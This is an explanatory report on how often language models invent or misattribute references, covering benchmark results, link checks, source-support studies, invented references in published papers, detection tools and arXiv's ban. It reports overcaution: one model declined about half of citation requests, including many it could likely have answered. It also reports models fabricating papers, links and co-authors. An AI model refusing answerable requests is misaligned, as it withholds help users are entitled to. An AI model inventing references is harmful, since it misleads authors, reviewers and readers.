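The team then compared the details of each verifiable reference with the true record. Authors had to match by surname and first initial, in order from the first author listed. A model could shorten the list with "et al.", but a list with a correct first author and invented co-authors failed. Only 14.9% of all responses were correct in every field.

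The table shows ten of the 26 models. The last column covers verifiable references only.

| Model | Released | Verifiable (%) | Partial match (%) | Fabricated (%) | Declined (%) | Author list right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Mar 2023 | 24.2 | 14.4 | 61.2 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 47.1 | 17.0 | 35.9 | 0.0 | 29.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mar 2025 | 34.6 | 14.8 | 50.6 | 0.0 | 55.6 |
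| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sep 2025 | 76.6 | 7.8 | 13.0 | 2.6 | 28.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | 52.3 | 10.7 | 36.4 | 0.5 | 59.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 77.6 | 3.5 | 18.5 | 0.3 | 78.7 |
| Mistral Small | Mar 2026 | 10.8 | 17.7 | 71.4 | 0.0 | 42.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | 75.8 | 9.4 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 68.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | Apr 2026 | 49.0 | 10.6 | 40.2 | 0.2 | 63.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 34.8 | 2.9 | 10.2 | 52.1 | 73.5 |

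Fabrication rates across all 26 models ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a very small model from the French developer Mistral. An average over such a mixed group is a poor guide to any product a person might use. The same is true of the average for the five models first released in 2026, which together fabricated 35.3% of their responses. Mistral Small produced about half of those fabrications. Without Mistral Small and Grok 4.3, the rate for the remaining three models, from OpenAI and Anthropic (the developer of Claude), is about 16%.

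Progress has also been uneven. OpenAI's models fabricated 35.9% of their references in May 2024 and 36.4% in December 2025, but 14.5% four months later. Topaz and colleagues point out that a newer model may do better partly because its training data includes more recent text. Wherever a developer supplied models of several sizes, the smallest produced the fewest verifiable references.

Finding a real paper and describing it correctly were separate abilities. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 named real papers almost equally often, but Sonnet got the authors right for 28.7% of those papers and Opus for 78.7%. As a result, 19.9% of Sonnet's responses were correct in every field, compared with 54.6% of Opus's, the best result of any model. GPT-5.5 reached 48.1%. Eleven of the 26 models got fewer than one response in ten completely right.

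Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2%, only because it declined so often. It answered 47.9% of requests, and its fabrication rate among those was 21.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 (13.3%), GPT-5.5 (14.5%) and Claude Opus 4.6 (18.6%) all had lower rates among the requests they answered. Opus 4.8 probably declined many requests for references it could have given correctly. If it had declined mainly the passages it knew least about, its remaining answers should have had a lower fabrication rate than those of a model that answered nearly everything, and they did not. This comparison is rough because the number of responses and the passages covered varied between models.

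Per hundred requests, Opus 4.6 gave about 78 verifiable references and 18 or 19 invented ones, while Opus 4.8 gave about 35 and 10. An author who chooses the more cautious Opus 4.8 therefore gets about 43 fewer verifiable references and 8 fewer invented ones. That is the better choice only if one invented reference does more than five times as much harm as one real reference does good, which it easily might if the author pastes the list into a manuscript unchecked.

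The absolute rates may overstate how often an ordinary author would encounter invented references. Fifty of the 69 passages came from papers in which the team had already found an invented reference, and such passages could be unusually hard to source. The team adjusted for differences between models in the mix of passages, but these passages still make up the same large share of the adjusted figures. When the models fabricated a reference, they generally made up a new one rather than repeating the one already found. The newest Google model in the study dates from April 2025, so the study doesn't show how Google's later models perform.

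### How the wording of the request matters

Asking for recent papers is riskier than asking for classics. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) asked four older models, again without search, for references on 144 research questions. When they limited the publication years, typically to a five-year range ending in 2025, the share of references that their software could match to a real paper fell from 38.1% to 11.9% for Claude Sonnet and from 23.5% to 1.9% for GPT-4o. For two smaller models, from Meta and Alibaba, the share fell from below 10% to about 1%.

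Fewer than 3% of the references broke the date rule. The models invented papers with dates that fit the rule, so checking only the format and date would not have caught them. Asking for a broad survey of the field, in contrast, raised Claude Sonnet's share of matched references to 47.5%, perhaps because a survey leaves room for well-known papers. These shares are somewhat low because the software left many references unresolved. In a hand check of 35 unresolved references, 16 were invented, 4 were real and the rest remained unclear.

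Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, found that all ten models he tested did worse on recent work. Of the references they gave when asked for "recent and influential" work, 74.1% were unmatched, compared with 55.0% for "seminal and foundational" work. These two figures must cover only part of the data, because the rate across all 69,557 references was lower than both, at about 42%.

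His rates for individual models run from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. But most of the references he counted as hallucinated closely resembled a real paper and narrowly missed his matching threshold. In a check of 75 such near misses, 71 were real. With a looser threshold, the rates run from 9.3% to 23.8%, which is probably closer to how often the models invent references outright.

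Newer models did not always invent fewer references. The rate for OpenAI's small model fell from 45.3% with GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% with GPT-5-mini, while the rate for Anthropic's rose from 48.8% with Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% with Haiku 4.5. Haiku's increase is smaller under the looser threshold, but it is still an increase.

Naser also found that checking whether a title recurs can filter out many invented references. Of the titles that only one model produced, 16.5% matched a real paper, compared with 87.4% of those that two models produced and 95.6% of those that three or more produced. Repeating the request to a single model helped almost as much, as 88.9% of titles that appeared in at least two of three runs were real. This works because a model tends to repeat papers it has retained, while its inventions vary from run to run.

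However, agreement between models favours famous papers. The typical matched reference in Naser's data had hundreds of citations, while the typical paper in the fields he studied has 50 to 100. An author who keeps only what several models agree on will lose correct references to obscure work, which are often the hardest to find by other means.

### Models that search

Everyday chatbots search the web for some questions and not for others, so studies of them can mix answers produced with and without search. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, from July 2026, tested the default version on topics from American orthopaedic guidelines. ChatGPT-5 invented 195 of 2,736 references, or 7.1%, and fewer than half of all its references were entirely correct. An earlier test of GPT-4o mini on similar material found that 7.9% of references were invented, but the browsing conditions were different.

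The rates were far higher in neurocritical care, a much narrower specialty. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, from August 2026, reports that 27% of the GPT references and 50% of the Grok references were invented, including some to clinical trials and guideline updates that never existed. The 7% rate for ChatGPT therefore applies to one subject and one setting.

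Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested models that could search the web by checking whether the web addresses they cited existed. They collected about 23,000 links from the answers of ten Google, OpenAI and Anthropic systems to 100 research questions. When a page failed to load, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of past web pages. They called a dead link stale if the archive had a copy, since the page had once existed, and counted it as hallucinated if there was no copy.

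The ten systems, all from 2024 or 2025, hallucinated 3.0% to 13.3% of the links by this definition, and 5% to 18% of the links were dead for either reason. Rao and colleagues call their estimates conservative, partly because they left out pages that block automated visitors. But a real page that disappeared before the archive saved it would also count as hallucinated, so the estimates could be too low or too high.

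A model with search results may still make up a web address. A system can be built to cite only pages it has opened, but commercial products may also let the model write addresses from memory. For four OpenAI models with ordinary search, none of the dead links had an archived copy, as one would expect if the addresses had not come from the search. Each of those models supplied only 300 to 400 links, so this finding rests on at most a few dozen dead links per model.

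Deep research agents, which plan and run many searches before writing a long report, hallucinated 10.7% of their links overall, compared with 4.8% for models that ran a single search. This comparison depends heavily on Google's agent, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which supplied nearly three-quarters of the agents' links. It hallucinated 13.3% of its links, while the same model with ordinary search hallucinated 4.8%. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, lower than any of OpenAI's ordinary search models, so longer research does not always produce more invented links. Rao and colleagues could not inspect either system, but they suggest that Google's agent may blend addresses from the pages it has read, and that OpenAI's may be able to cite only pages it has visited.

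In a larger set of questions covering 32 fields, medicine was one of the weaker fields. In healthcare and medicine, 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links were dead, compared with 7.1% for GPT-5.1 and 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In mathematics, 4.0% of Claude's links were dead. These figures include stale links as well as invented ones. Rao and colleagues also took the links from the search tools' records of their sources, so many of the dead links may reflect an outdated search index.

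Dead links are easy to detect. The team wrote a short program, urlhealth, that requests a page, checks the Wayback Machine if the page is missing, and classifies the link as live, dead, probably invented or unclear. The team gave three models the program and 435 questions, and let them correct their citations before finishing. The share of links that did not resolve fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

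Those results cover only confirmed failures, so "under 1%" is probably too low, though the gain is still large. The program could not classify 10% to 20% of the links, often because a publisher's site blocks automated visitors. When the team opened a sample of unclear links from the earlier runs in a real browser, 11% were dead. At that rate, the unclear links would add about two percentage points to GPT-5.1's failure rate. The paper also lists 1.8% of GPT-5.1's links as probably invented even with the program, perhaps because that count includes links the model proposed and later dropped.

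The model also has to act on what the program reports. In a trial run, the much smaller GPT-5-nano kept proposing addresses that urlhealth had already flagged, in one case through 14 rounds of correction, and 7.5% of its final links still failed.

*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) offers the best recent news on invented references, although that was not its main subject. The researchers asked five tools to find every article that mentions the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern that brings severe storms to western Europe. Schultz and colleagues had already published a review of the subject, with a list of 102 such articles. They ran the test in July and August 2026, with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and used a prompt that required evidence that the phrase appears in each article.

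Two tools running on GPT-5.6 Sol reported 42 and 40 articles, and two running on Claude Opus 5 reported 15 and 7. All 104 entries were on the list of real articles. Gemini reported 35 but named only 16, so nobody could check the other 19. The result is encouraging, but finding no invented articles among 104 entries is still compatible with an invention rate of nearly 3%, or higher given the overlap between the tools' lists.

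The problem with these tools was that they missed articles. The best of them found 42 of the 102, and all five together found 57. They missed many because they lacked access. After the researchers logged in to their university library, the GPT-5.6 coding agent found 82 articles, up from 42, and the Claude one found 79, up from 15. A reader who sees only the finished list can't tell that a website blocked the tool.

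### Whether the source supports the claim

A working link shows that a page exists, but the page may not be the one the answer describes or may not support the claim. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an October 2026 article on health misinformation, adds a test of whether the source is good enough for the reader's purpose. A small study in mice might fully support a sentence but still be a poor reason to change a medicine.

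*Med-V1* (Jin, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a reference can be real without supporting the claim it is cited for. GPT-4o and GPT-5 answered 40 medical questions with citations in seven formats. When the models were asked for PubMed identifiers alone, every identifier led to a real article, but 96.3% of GPT-4o's citations and 85.7% of GPT-5's did not support the claim beside them. In one case, GPT-5 cited an article on laparoscopic imaging for a claim about skin moisturisers. PubMed identifiers are numbers, and so many are in use that a made-up one will usually belong to some paper.

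With ordinary citation styles, between 45% and 83% of the references matched a record in PubMed. Among the matching references, 43% to 56% of GPT-4o's and 45% to 53% of GPT-5's did not support the claim they were cited for. GPT-5, the newer model, wrote several times as many claims per answer, but its references were no more likely to support them.

Those percentages are less alarming than they look. Med-V1, the small language model that judged the citations, read only titles and abstracts, and it agrees with human experts about three-quarters of the time on this kind of material. Jin and colleagues also ran it on 57,000 citations in published clinical guidelines, and it found support for only 54%. By this measure, the experts who write guidelines do about as well as GPT-5. Many of their citations presumably rest on details that appear only in the full text. The experiment is better evidence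 that GPT-5 had not improved on GPT-4o than that half of GPT-5's citations are wrong.

SourceCheckup, which Kevin Wu and colleagues published in April 2025, uses a language model to check whether the web pages cited in medical answers support them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues report in *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) that at least half of the responses contained something the cited sources did not fully support. Even for models that searched, working links did not guarantee full support, according to *When fluency outpaces provenance*. Rao and colleagues report that models without search gave working web addresses only 40% to 70% of the time, while the models with search in the same test avoided inventing addresses.

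The failure rate for whole responses is usually higher than the rate for single statements, because a response fails if even one of its statements is unsupported. If each statement had a 10% chance of lacking support, independent of the others, a response with ten statements would have about a 35% chance of passing.

Search can contribute to the problem. Rao and colleagues cite 2024 work by Jonas Wallat and colleagues, who found that for up to 57% of the citations in retrieval-based answers, the model had written the sentence from memory and then attached a document that looked similar. Such a citation can be correct only by luck. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) reports that in commercial deep research agents, working links and on-topic sources hid factual failures.

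In the newest medical study, from September 2026, Zhang and colleagues made the task easier by giving fourteen models the relevant sections of four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, along with 222 questions that those guidelines answer. The models had to follow each clinical claim with a word-for-word quote so that a doctor could verify the claim on the spot. Software checked whether the quote was in the guideline, and a language model then judged whether it supported every part of the claim. The table shows seven of the fourteen models.

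| Model | Claims with a genuine quote (%) | Quote supports the whole claim (%) | Same, after a search for better quotes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 97.6 | 72.0 | 92.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 36.3 | 13.2 | 29.3 |

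Larger and newer models have almost stopped inventing quotes when the text is in front of them. Claude Opus 5's 37.1% is not a hallucination rate, because in nearly all the remaining cases its quote supported part of the claim. It usually quoted too little. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotes, the share of its claims with full support rose to 85.1%. After the search, between 7% and 15% of claims from the first six models in the table still had no adequate quote.

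These conditions were favourable because every question had an answer in a particular section, and that section was usually among those supplied. On the open web, a model must also choose among sources of very different quality.

Language models can also misjudge how much a real paper says about a subject. After the search test, Al Kalbani and colleagues gave three tools the full text of all 102 weather articles and asked which ones discussed the Spanish plume in substance. The tools, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.5, correctly identified the 18 that did, but they also included between 40% and 79% of the 84 articles that only mentioned it in passing. An author who relied on these results could cite a real paper for a subject it barely covers. The tools then wrote summaries of the literature, and two experts who did not know which tool had written which found them largely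 accurate but not very insightful.

### A test that would settle the question

Topaz and colleagues counted papers but did not allow search, Rao and colleagues tested links, and Zhang and colleagues supplied the documents themselves. To learn whether fabrication has ended, someone would have to give the same requests to each current chatbot with search off and with search on, then check whether each cited paper exists, whether its details are right, and whether its full text supports the sentence that cites it.

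The requests would need to include obscure topics and papers from the past year, since models have done worst on those. The testers would report declined requests separately and give the invention rate both per request and per answer, so that the choice of denominator doesn't favor or penalize models that decline often. In at least a sample of cases, specialists would judge whether the reference supports the claim, without knowing whether a model or a person chose it. The sample would include references from good reviews written by people. Without that baseline, a 10% failure rate could mean that the model chooses references poorly or that specialists disagree about what counts as support.

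The sample would also have to be large. To show with 95% confidence that a chatbot invents fewer than one reference in a hundred, testers need to check about 300 references and find none invented. For one in a thousand they need about 3,000, and more if invented references tend to cluster in the same answer. Software can check whether a reference exists and whether its bibliographic details are correct, so a developer could run that part of the test before every release and publish the result in the system card, the document that describes how it tested a new model.

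## Invented references in published papers

An invented reference enters the scientific literature only if the author and every later moderator, reviewer and editor overlook it. By 2025 this was happening often enough to measure. In three of the four collections in the largest study, between two and four references in every thousand were probably invented. In the fourth, nearly 20 in every thousand were. Stricter counts are much lower but also show an increase.

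### The largest count

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. (This is a different Zhao from the one who tested requests for recent papers.) The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, three servers where authors post preprints, and from PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical articles. The team looked for references whose titles do not exist, in four steps:

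1. Software extracted the title of each reference and searched for it in an index built from two scholarly databases. This matched 95.1% of the references.
2. A language model went through the rest and removed entries that were probably not academic references, which left 2.33% unmatched.
3. Software extracted the remaining titles again, more carefully, and repeated the search. That left 1.54%.
4. The team looked up what remained in Google Scholar. They accepted a reference if they found a matching record, or if several papers had cited a work with the same title.

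Some real works fail all four steps because of a formatting error or because no database lists them. The share of unmatched references was fairly stable until ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so Zhao and colleagues used that level as a baseline and counted only the excess as invented. If 10 references in a thousand were unmatched before the release and 14 afterwards, they would estimate that 4 in a thousand were invented, but they could not identify which ones.

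| Collection | Main subjects | Invented references, August 2025 (%) | Number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computer science | 0.39 | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 0.21 | 478 |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law, humanities | 1.91 | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Medicine and biology | 0.27 | 8,140 |

If the trends continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. Nearly two-thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where the team checked a 10% sample of papers and scaled up the count.

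The estimate could be too low because a real title with invented authors counts as a match. An invented title that several papers have already cited also counts, and the team found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that exist only as citations. The estimate could be too high if something else, such as slower indexing of new work, made references harder to match after 2022. But the pattern across arXiv points to language models. Subfields whose abstracts show more signs of model-assisted writing had more invented references (a correlation of 0.44), as did individual papers with more of those signs.

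Most of the affected papers have otherwise ordinary reference lists. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by 0.1 points. One would expect this pattern if authors take mostly real references from a chatbot and miss the invented ones, whereas a few wholly fake papers could not produce it.

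Authors who cite invented references tend to be newcomers. Zhao and colleagues compared the last author of each affected paper with other authors who published in the same field at the same time. Up to 2022, those who later cited invented work had published 62% fewer papers on arXiv, 73% fewer on SSRN and 27% fewer in PubMed Central. By 2025 they had largely caught up in yearly output. People working alone or in small teams also had higher rates of invented references. Newcomers know less of the literature, so they are less likely to notice that a paper doesn't exist, and people working alone have no colleague to notice it for them.

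The invented references often credit prominent people. They were 22% less likely than real ones to name a researcher with a publication record, but when they did, that researcher had on average 69% more publications and 58% more citations than those named in comparable real references. Male names were also more common, by 6.4 percentage points. Real references in the same papers leaned towards prominent authors too. If chatbots suggested those as well, their effect on who gets credit could be much larger than the effect of the invented references alone, because real references are far more numerous.

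### Counting papers instead of references

Maxim Topaz, who also led the closed-book biomedical test, published an audit of PubMed Central in *The Lancet* in 2026. His team found an invented reference in one of every 277 papers from the first seven weeks of that year, up from one in 458 in 2025 and one in 2,828 in 2023, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

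One in 277 is 0.36%, which looks close to the rates in the table. But the *Lancet* figure is a share of papers, and the table gives shares of references. A biomedical paper has about 50 references. If each had a 0.27% chance of being invented, independent of the others, the chance that a paper contained at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.0027)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.126

or about one paper in eight. Invented references tend to come in groups, so the real share of papers would be lower. Even so, the two studies disagree widely. Zhao and colleagues' rate for August 2025 implies about 135 invented references per thousand biomedical papers, while the *Lancet* audit's figures for 2025 imply about three.

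Differences in method explain much of this gap. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) compares the methods. The *Lancet* team checked only references with a DOI or a PubMed identifier, about 97 million out of 126 million. They counted a reference as invented only if the identifier's record did not match the citation and the title appeared in none of the major databases. They missed any invented reference with no identifier, so the 4,046 cases they found are best read as a minimum. Zhao and colleagues' figure has wider coverage, but it is based on a statistical excess that nobody has checked case by case.

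A third count falls between them. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) covers about 4,000 publications from 2025, which reporters at *Nature* analysed with Grounded AI, a company that sells reference checking. They took the 100 publications that the company's software rated most suspicious and looked up the references by hand. In 65 of them, at least one reference was to a publication they could not find. That is 1.6% of the sample, or more than 110,000 publications if the rate holds for the roughly 7 million published that year. The software had flagged a few hundred more that nobody checked, so the true share in the sample is probably higher.

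### False alarms and chimeric references

A careless method can greatly inflate such figures. In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 recent survey papers about language models could not be traced. After a reader asked how that figure fitted with the paper's own breakdown of errors, İlter re-examined the data. The corrected version, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026), appeared in November and puts the rate at 0.14%.

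The first version read references from the text of PDF files. Extracting that text often deleted the spaces, so a DOI ran into whatever followed it. The software then failed to find the altered DOI and recorded it as hallucinated. It also mistook fragments of tables and captions for references, and it extracted no citations at all from 16 of the 50 papers. For the re-audit, İlter read the reference lists from the authors' source files and searched by hand for the doubtful cases. Of the 939 citations that the first version had labeled phantoms, 652 led straight to the cited work, and none turned out to be invented.

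The re-audit found 13 invented references among 9,012, nine of them chimeric. One cited Self-Refine, a real 2023 paper, under its correct arXiv identifier but with invented authors and "with GPT-4" added to the title. Looking up the identifier would seem to confirm that reference. Another named a real system, ContrastiveMix, but listed three people who had not written the ContrastiveMix paper and gave a title on a different subject. İlter also had software compare author lists, but this flagged only two of the nine. In five cases, the title had changed so much that the search did not find the real paper, so the software had no author list to compare.

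In this sample, only 0.14% of the references were invented, but four of the 50 papers (8%) contained at least one, because survey papers have long reference lists. Eleven of the 13 invented references came from two papers, so the sample gives only an imprecise estimate of the rate. No second person checked the verdicts.

The extraction problem affects Zhao and colleagues' estimate much less. They took most of their references from source files or structured records, and subtracting the baseline removes errors that occurred equally often before 2023. Their 0.39% for arXiv and İlter's 0.14% come from very different methods and samples, but both are under four references per thousand, and neither supports a figure like 17%.

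### What authors and reviewers do

In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 94 researchers how they handle references. Thirty-nine (41.5%) said they paste ready-made reference entries into their papers without checking them. Of the 75 who use AI tools, 13 said they cite tool-suggested papers without reading them. Of the 30 who answered questions about reviewing, 23 said they do not check references thoroughly, and 24 had never suspected a fake one.

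With only 30 reviewers in the sample, the true share who skip a thorough check could be anywhere from about 59% to 88%. People also tend to overstate how careful they are, so the real habits may be worse. Of the 94 people surveyed, 86 put the main responsibility on authors, as journals do. If reviewers rely on authors and authors trust a tool, nobody checks the references.

Researchers were copying references without checking them before chatbots existed. Xu and colleagues also examined 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security. Between 2020 and 2024, 0.76% to 0.98% of each year's papers contained an untraceable or badly wrong reference, compared with 1.61% in 2025. Sixteen papers gave the same wrong title for a real paper about a method called AugMix. The team traced the error to the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that many conferences use for peer review.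 Someone counting such errors without a baseline could easily blame them on language models.

Some authors check their references and still miss an invented one. In January 2026 Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse who studies fabricated papers, learned that a paper in a dental journal had cited him as the author of a *Nature* article he never wrote. The title resembled one of his preprints. A co-author of the dental paper told Naddaf and Quill that the authors had used ChatGPT to help find references and had verified them all, but that this corrupted one had slipped in during drafting. The journal corrected the reference in March.

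Expert reviewers also miss invented references. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) analysed 100 of them in 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, where three to five reviewers had read each paper. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) searched two years of papers from three conferences on language technology and found nearly 300 with at least one invented reference. Half of these papers came from the most recent conference, held in late 2025.

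In 2026 the organisers of ACL, one of the three, used software to check the final versions of accepted papers and had experts review everything it flagged. They rejected more than 100 papers that had already passed peer review, according to the chairs' statement (ACL, 2026). Reviewers had caught many other cases earlier, so peer review does stop some of them.

By August 2025, 2.2% of references in the manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected were invented, several times the rate in accepted papers. But auditing reference lists is not the moderators' job, and they accept far more papers than they reject. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the invented references submitted to arXiv end up on the site.

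The team also checked the journal versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and 85.3% of the invented references were still there. That figure leaves out papers that editors rejected. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, told Naddaf and Quill that she rejected a quarter of some 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. Grounded AI's chief executive, who has a product to sell, said that its software flags about ten times as many suspect references in submissions as in published work. Some editors stop many invented references by rejecting whole papers, but papers that get past them usually keep theirs.

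### Checking by software

Reading every reference list by hand is slow. Xu and colleagues' software flagged 2,530 references out of 2.2 million, and 16 people spent about a month checking them and found that only 29% were invalid. In *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, 30 of 464 suspicious references were hallucinated.

*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares reference checkers on two sets of references. The first set consists of real references that language models altered. The second comes from actual manuscripts, with 467 references labelled fake and 2,889 labelled real. "Fake" here includes a real paper cited with a wrong author or venue. The table shows the share of fakes each checker caught and the share of real references it wrongly flagged.

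| Checker | Altered set: fakes caught (%) | Altered set: real ones flagged (%) | Manuscripts: fakes caught (%) | Manuscripts: real ones flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.4 | 0.0 | 78.4 | 47.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.2 | 14.2 | 75.2 | 14.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0 | 93.8 | 74.7 | 26.2 |
| GPTZero | 72.4 | 17.4 | 72.4 | 47.0 |
| CiteAudit | 97.1 | 3.8 | 95.1 | 5.2 |

GPT-5.2 flagged none of the real references in the clean first set as fake, but it flagged nearly half of the real ones from manuscripts, where entries are often incomplete or oddly formatted. GPTZero, a commercial checker, did about as badly. CiteAudit, which searches the web and scholarly databases before classifying a reference, did much better, but the team that built it also built the test.

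In *CITECHECK*, Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) used the same approach of looking up a record and then comparing it with the reference. Their system sorted physics references into correct, slightly wrong and invented with 88.9% accuracy, 5.7 percentage points better than the best general chatbot in the test. But a language model produced all the errors in that test, and GPT-5.2's results in the table show how poorly such a test can predict performance on real manuscripts.

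Even CiteAudit would produce far more false alarms than correct ones in ordinary use, because invented references are so rare. Suppose that 300 of every 100,000 references are invented. At the rates in the table, CiteAudit would catch 285 of them and also flag about 5,100 real ones, or 18 false alarms for each correct one. This is manageable for an author, since a paper with 50 references would produce two or three false alarms, each of which takes a few minutes to clear. But an editor who rejected papers based only on CiteAudit's flags would mostly be rejecting the work of honest authors.

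Free tools have the same weakness. Badalova and Mayr tested five of them on 104 references, 33 of which were faulty. RefChecker caught 32 of the faulty references but also wrongly flagged 36 of the 71 good ones. HalluCiteChecker wrongly flagged only 20 but caught just 18 of the faulty ones.

### After publication

By February 2026, publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the affected papers in the *Lancet* audit. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of JAMA journals, argue in a commentary on the audit that publishers should retract any paper with an invented reference, which they hope would make authors check more carefully. Topaz would reserve retraction for papers whose conclusions depend on invented work, such as one in which 18 of 30 references appeared to be fake. Only one or two references were invented in 91% of the affected papers, and he thinks many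 of those are honest mistakes that call for a correction.

David Resnik, who studies research integrity at the US National Institutes of Health, also wants the decision to depend on how the paper uses the reference. He and Mohammad Hosseini of Northwestern University argue that in a literature review the references can serve as the data, so inventing them amounts to fabricating data. This makes it more serious that the audit also found a fabrication rate 57% higher in review articles than in other papers.

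Hosseini told Retraction Watch that the audit was "simplistic" because it did not separate references that matter to a paper's conclusions from those that don't. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, called the findings serious but wanted more detail about the AI system the team used to tell invented references from formatting errors.

Official reports have the same problem. In late 2025, Retraction Watch found at least 14 fake references in a World Bank paper on obesity trends. A prominent US government report on children's health also cited work that did not exist, and officials played this down, according to an article in *Science* that Zhao and colleagues cite. Zhao and colleagues expect hallucinations to be more common in government reports than in science, which has reviewers and citation databases, but nobody has counted them in government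 reports on a similar scale.

### arXiv's one-year ban

According to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), the one-year ban for unchecked AI output that arXiv announced in May 2026 requires "incontrovertible evidence". Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computing section, gave two examples of such evidence. One was hallucinated references, and the other was a chatbot's note left in the text, such as an instruction to replace made-up figures in a table with real ones. He argued that a paper containing such evidence cannot be trusted on anything else.

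After the one-year ban, authors must get their papers accepted by a reputable peer-reviewed journal or conference before posting them on arXiv. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, described a somewhat milder rule to CERN Courier, in which the requirement applies in some cases and typically ends after three such papers. All co-authors are normally liable, unless someone added them without their consent. arXiv finds suspect papers through a detection algorithm and reader complaints.

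Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern, welcomed the aim but doubted that arXiv could enforce the ban. Staff have to judge each case and answer appeals. Even at three per paper, the estimated 3,353 invented references in August 2025 would mean more than a thousand cases in that month. Richardson argued that authors will have little reason to change if arXiv pursues only a few of them. The standard of proof also makes enforcement harder, because a chimeric reference with a correct identifier can look like a clumsy mistake.

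Anna Abalkina, of the Free University of Berlin, supported the ban as a measure against paper mills, businesses that produce papers and sell authorship. She said research has many rules but few ways of enforcing them. The one-year ban probably works best at deterring people who post to arXiv regularly, since someone who bought authorship of a single paper has much less to lose.

There is little evidence so far of what the ban has achieved. arXiv did ban a group of authors over hallucinated references in May, according to the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 (2026), which relayed a report from *Nature*. Submissions kept growing, from about 30,000 a month between March and July to 40,000 in September. arXiv limited each author to two submissions a month in October but still received 42,000 papers that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author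 cap* (2026).

Submissions kept growing after the ban, but authors could also be checking their references better. Zhao and colleagues' arXiv data end in August 2025, nine months before the ban. Applying their method to papers posted before and after May 2026, on arXiv and on a server without such a ban, could show whether the share of invented references fell further on arXiv.

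## Invented rulings and unreliable legal answers

Courts have stronger means than journals of making people check their citations. A judge can fine a lawyer, reject a filing or bar the lawyer from practice, and the opposing side has a strong incentive to look up the citations. So far, professional duty and penalties have not made it safe to rely on a language model even in litigation, where they should work best. Courts were still dealing with invented rulings from lawyers in November 2026, more than three years after the first well-known sanction, although the number of new cases appears to be falling. Penalties are also less effective against misdescriptions of real rulings, and most of the people caught were representing themselves, so they had no licence that a court could take away.

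### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim because an international treaty, the Montreal Convention, sets a two-year time limit. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused that time limit.

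Schwartz had about 30 years' experience, all of it in state courts. His firm had no account with Westlaw or LexisNexis, the two main American legal databases, and the service it did use gave him limited access to federal cases. He had heard of ChatGPT from the press and his family, and assumed it was "like a super search engine". The sanctions order by Castel, in *Mata v. Avianca*, records what followed in 2023:

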